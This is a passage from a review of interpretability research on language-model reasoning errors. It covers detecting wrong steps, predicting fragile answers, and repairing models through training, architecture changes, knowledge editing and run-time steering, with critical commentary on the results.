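The tests used expressions built from "true" and "false", arithmetic expressions and the school word problems of GSM8K. They compared the method with ten others, which used either the model's output probabilities or simpler measures of its internal state. The table gives the same kind of ranking score as before, now for telling wrong steps from right ones. It also shows what catching 95% of the errors among 10,000 steps would involve, calculated from the published error and false-alarm rates.

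| Task | Best other method | Graph method | Wrong steps per 10,000 | Wrong steps caught | Correct steps flagged |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| True/false expressions | 0.59 | 0.76 | 20 | 19 | 7,901 |
| Arithmetic | 0.76 | 0.92 | 120 | 114 | 3,664 |
| Word problems | 0.63 | 0.70 | 660 | 627 | 7,436 |

The graph method was clearly better than the others at ranking steps by how likely they were to be wrong, but when errors are rare, a method that ranks well can still flag too many correct steps to be practical. Even in arithmetic, only 3% of the flagged steps would be wrong. On word problems, a user would have to check about 8,000 of the 10,000 steps. A stricter threshold would reduce the false alarms but miss more errors.

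The method kept its advantage on arithmetic expressions with five, seven and ten operators, as the model's accuracy on complete problems fell from 87% to 53%. But Zhao and colleagues split the data at random, so the classifier had seen expressions of all these lengths in training. The result doesn't show that a classifier trained on short expressions would work on longer ones.

The method also did badly when it had to detect errors in a different kind of task from the one it was trained on.

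| Trained on | Tested on true/false expressions | Tested on arithmetic | Tested on word problems |
|---|---|---|---|
| True/false expressions | 0.76 | 0.70 | 0.44 |
| Arithmetic | 0.62 | 0.92 | 0.57 |
| Word problems | 0.46 | 0.55 | 0.70 |
| All three | 0.65 | 0.91 | 0.71 |

Scores below 0.5 are worse than guessing. The signs of error hardly carried over even between arithmetic expressions and word problems that involve arithmetic. One classifier could learn all three tasks fairly well, but only when trained on examples of each. This suggests that the classifier learns signs of error specific to each task rather than a general sign of faulty reasoning.

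Some signs of an error were present before the model wrote the step. With the graph built at the end of the previous step, the classifier scored 0.86 instead of 0.92 on arithmetic, and its score on word problems was unchanged. The classifier may be detecting an upcoming mistake, or just that the next step is hard.

The shape of the graph contributed less to the arithmetic score than the measures of individual features did. Removing all the measures of how the graph is connected lowered the score only from 0.92 to 0.91, while removing those of how strongly individual features respond and influence the output lowered it to 0.88. Zhao and colleagues also used the graphs to find features involved in two errors and correct those errors, which is different from predicting errors in general.

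The labels for the word problems were also imperfect. A larger language model produced them, and when the researchers checked its labels on the other two tasks, they matched people's on 84% of steps, compared with 87% agreement between people. The method also requires full access to the model and far more computation than the alternatives, so Zhao and colleagues present it as a research tool, not a practical checker. They have tested it on only one model.

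### Telling robust answers from fragile ones

A correct answer can also be fragile, meaning that the model would fail if the question were reworded. *AIMO Interpretability Challenge* (Štefánik, Mondorf and colleagues, 2026) describes a 2026 competition to detect this fragility from the model's internals. AIMO, the AI Mathematical Olympiad, is a contest in which AI systems solve difficult competition problems. In the new challenge, participants receive a problem, a model that solved it and a type of change to the problem, and must predict whether the model would also solve the changed versions.

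To create those versions, mathematicians break each solution down into steps that a program can follow with new numbers or conditions. The organisers can then reword the problem, rename its variables, or add distractions or typos. An answer counts as fragile if the model fails on most of the changed versions. The organisers planned to use 180 problems and at least eight models, which would give about 1,200 training cases and 240 test cases.

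Some published examples show fragile behaviour in recent models. GPT-5.2's accuracy on a geometry problem fell from 100% to 60% when the problem was reworded, and Gemini 3.1 Pro's accuracy on another problem fell from 60% to 30% when the text contained typos. These are selected cases, so they don't show how common such drops are. All the figures published for these examples are multiples of 10%, which suggests that they may rest on as few as ten attempts each. In that case, a fall from six successes to three could easily be due to chance.

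Before the competition, the organisers tried two simple predictors on an 8-billion-parameter reasoning model. A probe of the model's internal state at the end of the prompt was right 58% of the time (±7.5 points), and a classifier based on the model's confidence while it reasoned was right 69% of the time (±10.1 points). Guessing would be right 50% of the time, so the probe may be barely better than guessing.

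The better of these predictors required no knowledge of how the model solves the problems. The competition's rules also let participants use any signal from the model, including its output probabilities. A high score would therefore show that robustness is predictable, but not necessarily that the participant understood the model's internal strategy.

The competition's website, the Fields Model Initiative's *AIMO Interpretability Challenge*, lists October 25, 2026 as the submission deadline and December 11 as the workshop date. The organisers had planned to publish the final ranking on December 1, but no final results appear to be public as of early December.

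### What a user can rely on today

For a narrow task with a known mechanism, a user with full access to the model can use counterfactual simulation to decide which answers to check first. A company that runs an open model on thousands of similar requests could send the lowest-scoring answers to a person for review. It would still need its own labelled examples to choose the cutoff, because a ranking score can't be used on its own to estimate how many wrong answers would get through.

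Confidence is much easier to use and works well in some familiar settings. On ordinary name prompts, Llama's confidence ranked right answers above wrong ones with a score of 0.94, but the score fell to 0.65 when the prompts were reworded. A confidence threshold that works on one kind of prompt can fail on another without warning.

People who use commercial models usually can't see the internal values that most of these methods need, but they can apply the idea behind the AIMO challenge by asking the same question in several forms and comparing the answers. Disagreement is a good reason to suspect an error, while agreement is weaker evidence that the answer is right, because a model can make the same mistake every time. When a program can check the answer, as with a sum or a puzzle solution, using one is safer than relying on any of these predictors.

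No method tested so far can predict from a model's internals the problem size at which it will start to fail. *Rigorous Interpretation Is a Form of Evaluation* (2026) describes detecting failures to generalise as "a significant challenge" for current interpretability. A direct test would be to develop a predictor on short problems and then apply it to longer ones, but none of the three prediction studies above did this. Until such a test succeeds, a user who needs a model to multiply eight-digit numbers has to test it on numbers of that length.

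## Using the findings to improve models

If a known mechanism causes an error, changing the mechanism should remove the error. Researchers have tried this by changing how a model is trained, how its layers connect, how it stores new facts, and what happens inside it as it answers. Changes to training and architecture have generally achieved more than attempts to correct a model that is already trained.

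### Training the missing step

The model that Bai and colleagues trained on multiplication in the standard way never learned the middle digits, and a probe could recover the running sum from it only poorly. They therefore trained a new model with extra feedback on that sum. They attached a simple linear readout to each of two attention heads in the second layer. As the model produced each digit of the answer, the readouts had to predict the running sum for that column, and training adjusted the whole model to improve both the digits and the predictions:

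total loss = usual loss on the answer digits + λ × average squared error of the running sums

The number λ sets the weight of the second term. For 12 × 34, the running sums are 8, 10 and 4. If a readout predicted 8, 7 and 4, its average squared error would be (0 + 9 + 0)/3 = 3. The usual loss trains the model only to output 0 as the middle digit, while the extra term also trains it to represent the running sum of 10, which includes the 1 to carry.

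The repair raised accuracy on four-digit multiplication from about 1% to 99% without the model writing out intermediate steps. The repaired model's attention patterns resembled those of the model trained on worked solutions, although one head also attended to all the relevant digits at once. The repair therefore seems to have produced roughly the mechanism that the failing model lacked.

Bai and colleagues acknowledge that the extra loss is specific to this task. Someone has to know that the running sum is the useful intermediate quantity, then calculate it for every training problem with a program that could do the multiplication itself. For most tasks people give language models, nobody knows which intermediate quantity would help.

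Prakash, Ren and colleagues (2025), in *Constructive Circuit Amplification*, describe a method that doesn't require this knowledge. They take school word problems that a model can solve but sometimes gets wrong, and collect a right and a wrong solution to each. To find the token where the wrong solution goes wrong, they give the model longer and longer beginnings of that solution until it no longer finishes correctly. In a problem about pupils, Gemma 2 9B wrote that six girls were absent and then wrote "but". It got the right answer if the next word was "the" and the wrong one if it was "no".

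Next, the method searches for attention heads and neurons that favour the right word when their output is doubled. It then trains only those components, for at most 50 small updates. Accuracy on the GSM-Symbolic problems rose by up to 11.4%, with changes to as few as 1.59% of the components and little effect on three general tests. However, the test problems came from the same 100 templates as the training problems, so the gain doesn't show that the models could solve new or longer kinds of problem. The method also doesn't explain what the selected components compute.

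*Towards Understanding Fine-Tuning Mechanisms of LLMs via Circuit Analysis* reports a similar benefit on five mathematical tasks.

The experiments in that 2025 paper used LoRA, a common method of fine-tuning (giving a model extra training). LoRA leaves the original weights unchanged and trains small additions to them. Using the paper's findings about circuits to guide LoRA led to higher accuracy with fewer trained parameters.

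Choosing components before training works only if training doesn't shift the task to other components. *Open Problems in Mechanistic Interpretability* (2025) cites evidence that fine-tuning mostly makes shallow edits to existing circuits. But *Thinking Sparks!* (2025) found attention heads that hardly mattered in the original model and became critical after training on mathematics. *Beyond Static Interpretability* (2026) also found that methods based on the original weights don't predict how mechanisms shift during fine-tuning.

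### Letting early layers use late results

Back-patching corrected many errors on two-step questions, but only when researchers already knew the right answer. In *Back Attention*, Yu, Belinkov and Ananiadou (2025) built a component that learns which information to send back.

The first analysis covered 568 questions about people, such as "Mozart's mother's spouse is", in Llama 2 7B. It compared the model's scores for the right answer (Leopold), the bridge entity (Maria, the mother) and the person reached by skipping a step (Constanze, Mozart's own wife). The right answer scored highest in 52.3% of cases and the bridge entity in 42.4%. When the bridge entity scored highest, the last token had drawn heavily on late-layer information from the word "mother", which supports "Maria" directly, and only about four layers remained to get from Maria to Leopold.

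With back attention, the model runs once and saves its internal states. It then runs again, and an early layer can attend to the saved states of later layers. In the Mozart example, information from layers 27 to 30 entered the second run at layer 6, before most of the layers that look up facts. The table shows accuracy before and after Yu and colleagues trained back attention in four models.

| Model | Two-step factual questions | Arithmetic word problems (MultiArith) |
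|---|---|---|
| Llama 3 8B | 12% → 48% | 21% → 89% |
| Llama 3.1 8B | 9% → 43% | 30% → 86% |
| Llama 3.2 3B | 7% → 37% | 15% → 53% |
| Mistral 7B | 9% → 40% | 26% → 47% |

These gains overstate the effect of the new connection, because the original models had no extra training on the tasks. Two other comparisons are fairer. When Yu and colleagues trained small transformers from scratch on addition, a one-layer model got 84% right, a two-layer model 93%, and a one-layer model with back attention 94%. In the original Llama 7B, back attention worked best at layer 6 and steadily less well at higher layers, as expected from the diagnosis. The main drawback is that back attention requires a second run through the model.

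A looped model takes the idea further by running the same layers many times. Huginn, the main example in *LoopCD* (2026), has two opening layers, four layers that run 32 times, and two closing layers. It saves memory by storing the weights of only 8 layers, but it still has to compute through 132 layers (2 + 4 × 32 + 2).

Zhang and colleagues fixed the failures on two-step questions with an unfamiliar second fact by looping the model, so that its lower four and upper four layers share the same weights. The layers that learn a fact on its own then also do the second lookup. Their other fix, training the upper layers on the missing facts, required an extra training stage.

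Looping also works in larger language models. *Looped World Models* (2026) reports that Ouro, a set of looped models trained through the usual stages, is two to three times as parameter-efficient as standard models.

But more loops don't guarantee success on longer inputs. *Beyond the Training Horizon* (2026) examined two looped transformers that could handle longer inputs than they were trained on. At extreme lengths, their internal states degraded until the next loop could no longer use them properly, and the models did little to correct the resulting errors. So looping can remove the limit on depth but still let small errors accumulate. When the task allowed a shortcut, a model could also succeed on longer inputs without going through the intended intermediate states.

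### Updating facts so that a model can reason with them

Knowledge editing changes a fact in a model without retraining all of it. An edited model may answer a direct question about the new fact correctly but fail to use that fact in a question that combines it with another. For example, after an edit changes the baseball player Eddie Mathews's citizenship to British, the model may still give Washington, D.C. as the capital of his country.

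Yao and colleagues attribute this to which layers are edited. The editing methods ROME and MEMIT change early layers, while WISE changes late ones. A model usually does the first lookup in its early layers and the second in later ones, so an edit in only one place can miss the lookup that uses the edited fact. The results fit this explanation: ROME did worse when the edited fact was the second step, and WISE did worse when it was the first.

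CaKE uses training examples that require a new fact at different stages. Suppose the new fact is that a certain person is a citizen of Japan. In one example, three people wear red, blue and green, and the model has to name the country of the person in green. It must work out who that is before it can use the new fact. In another, Japan appears on page 6 of a book and China on page 72, and the model has to find the page for the person's country. It must use the new fact first, then find the page for Japan. CaKE trains the model on these examples using LoRA in every layer.

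The table shows results for Llama 3 8B on MQuAKE-CF, a test with questions of two to four steps.

| Method | Individual steps correct | Multi-step questions correct |
|---|---|---|
| ROME (early layers) | 87% | 18% |
| MEMIT (early layers) | 76% | 12% |
| WISE (late layers) | 38% | 24% |
| LoRA on plain statements of the fact | 66% | 28% |
| CaKE | 91% | 57% |

CaKE also improved accuracy on three- and four-step questions, although its training examples had only two steps. The model's scores on four general tests changed by less than one percentage point. In Llama 3 70B, plain LoRA did much better than it had before, and CaKE's lead over it on multi-step questions shrank from 30 points to 12. CaKE's examples were also more varied than the plain statements, so the comparison doesn't show how much of the gain came from designing them around the circuit. *Addressing the Reasoning Gap* (2026)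 continues this line of work with an automatic search for the circuits to edit.

### Correcting a finished model

When a probe can read the right count inside a model that answers wrongly, an obvious repair is to connect that count to the output. Garcia retrained only the nine vectors that Qwen3-8B uses to score the digits 1 to 9. This raised the model's accuracy from 14% to 61% when it had to choose among those digits. The repair also became less reliable as the count grew, working for 96% of counts of one or two but only 30% to 51% of counts from four to seven.

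When the model could write freely, the same repair produced no correct answers. It also transferred badly between formats, with vectors trained on artificial prompts lowering accuracy in the chat format from 91% to 46%. Forcing the output to match a probe's reading worked better, with 72% correct in free text, but this needs a separately trained probe at every step. The most successful practical fix was LoRA training of the attention layers on counting and similar tasks, which reached 83% and is close to ordinary fine-tuning.

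Ait Hou and colleagues tried to correct miscounts without training. Qwen2.5 32B tends to answer with an even number when the correct count is odd, and they traced much of this tendency to a late MLP layer. Multiplying that layer's output by −0.5 corrected 20% of the errors on odd counts in this model and 25% in the 14B version. In Gemma 2 27B, which makes the same kind of mistake, it corrected only 5.5%. In Qwen, the change also made 182 correct answers wrong while fixing 84 wrong ones.

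The researchers also tried to predict where the change would work. They expected almost no effect on Mistral Small 24B because its wrong answers were widely spread, but the change corrected 28% of its errors. So neither the kind of mistake nor how concentrated the wrong answers were reliably predicted whether the change would transfer.

Basu, Patel and colleagues (2026) tested run-time corrections on a task with more serious consequences in *Interpretability without actionability*. Two models read 400 descriptions of patients or messages from patients, 144 of which described a medical hazard. Qwen2.5 7B detected 65 of these (45%). A probe of its internal state separated hazardous from harmless cases with a ranking score of 0.982.

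The researchers then tried four ways to make the models act on such information. The first used Steerling-8B, which passes information through 33,732 named medical concepts that users can set by hand. For Qwen, they trained a sparse autoencoder, a network that breaks internal states into features meant to be recognisable, and adjusted the features associated with hazards. They also shifted Qwen's internal state at two layers in the direction that separated detected hazards from missed ones. The table shows each method's results at its best reported strength.

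| Method | Missed hazards corrected | Correct detections lost |
|---|---|---|
| Setting medical concepts in Steerling-8B | 17 of 85 (20%) | 25 of 47 (53%) |
| Setting sparse autoencoder features in Qwen | 0 of 79 | 0 of 65 |
| Shifting Qwen's state at layer 22 | 16 of 79 (20%) | 5 of 65 (8%) |
| Shifting Qwen's state at layer 23 | 19 of 79 (24%) | 4 of 65 (6%) |

Setting the chosen medical concepts worked no better than setting random ones. Even the best method left 76% of the missed hazards uncorrected, and that result may overstate how well the method works, because the researchers calculated the direction from the same cases they tested it on. The table also leaves out the 256 harmless cases, so it doesn't show whether the corrections caused more false alarms.

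Basu and colleagues report a gap of 53 percentage points between what Qwen represents and what it does, but they calculate it by subtracting Qwen's detection rate from the probe's ranking score, which measure different things. The probe may also have partly learned where the cases came from. Doctors wrote 132 of the 144 hazardous cases, while 188 of the 256 harmless ones were real patient messages. A classifier that recognised only the source would get a ranking score of 0.83.

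The detection rate is uncertain too. The program that judged the answers missed some in which Qwen recommended urgent action in words the program did not recognize. A refined version raised the detection rate from 45% to 73%, which suggests that Qwen caught about 40 of the 79 hazards counted as missed. The study is still good evidence that a quantity that can be read from inside a model can be hard to use to correct its answers, but the size of the gap is unclear.

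Basu and colleagues suggest using the probe as a separate monitor that flags risky cases for a person to check. This doesn't require repairing the model, though the monitor would need testing on a realistic set of cases, in which hazards are rare.

### Does mechanistic work pay off?

AI Frontiers' *The Misguided Quest for Mechanistic AI Interpretability* (2025) argues that attempts to explain models through neurons and circuits have had almost no practical benefit. It claims that an explanation short enough for a person to understand must leave out most of what a very large model does, including the unusual cases where errors are most dangerous. It cites a Google DeepMind study of Chinchilla, a 70-billion-parameter model, in which researchers spent months identifying components for one task, and those components worked less well when the format changed slightly. It also notes that DeepMind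 gave sparse autoencoders lower priority in March 2025, after they did worse than a simple baseline at detecting harmful intent.

The counting and clinical results support this criticism for finished models, since the repairs often depended on the format, failed to transfer or made correct answers wrong. The commentary recommends working with patterns spread across many neurons instead, an approach that its author also uses. The most successful method in the clinical study was of this kind and did better than the sparse autoencoder, but it corrected only a quarter of the errors.

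Findings about how models compute answers have been of some use for training and architecture. In experiments on two-step facts, the standard model never learned to handle an unfamiliar second fact, even with far more training, but sharing weights across layers largely fixed this. Looped transformers, which share weights this way, existed before this diagnosis, so the findings explain why they help but did not lead to their invention. The evidence also comes from small models, and the largest in any of these repair experiments had 70 billion parameters.

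A harder test for mechanism-based repairs is whether they work better than remedies that require no knowledge of the mechanism. The table compares the two where researchers have tried both. The multiplication results come from different studies that used different models and amounts of data.

| Problem | Repair based on a mechanism | Simpler remedy |
|---|---|---|
| Multiplying four-digit numbers, small transformers | Running-sum loss: 99% correct | Padded numbers, reversed answers and more varied problems: 100% correct |
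| Counting list items, Qwen2.5 32B | Scaling a late layer: 20% of errors on odd counts corrected, but more answers broken than fixed | Listing the items before answering: 98% to 100% correct |
| Counting in free text, Qwen3-8B | New digit vectors: 0% correct | LoRA on counting and similar tasks: 83% correct |
| Multi-step questions with edited facts, Llama 3 8B | CaKE: 57% correct | LoRA on plain statements: 28% correct |

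Having the model write out its steps is often the easiest remedy. Listing the items also brought Gemma 2 27B to at least 98% and OLMo 2 32B to at least 97%, although OLMo makes a different kind of mistake from the other two models. For two-step questions, a model can write down the bridge entity first. But written steps use extra tokens, and a model can still get an intermediate step wrong.

Tools are more reliable for tasks they can do. A short program can multiply numbers or count list items exactly at any practical size, provided the model copies the input correctly. More training data can also help, as the multiplication results show, but only if it trains the missing step. A user who needs an accurate count is better off asking for a list or running a program. Knowing the mechanism is more useful to developers deciding what to train or how to connect the layers, especially for tasks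 no program can do and for answers the model must give without written steps.
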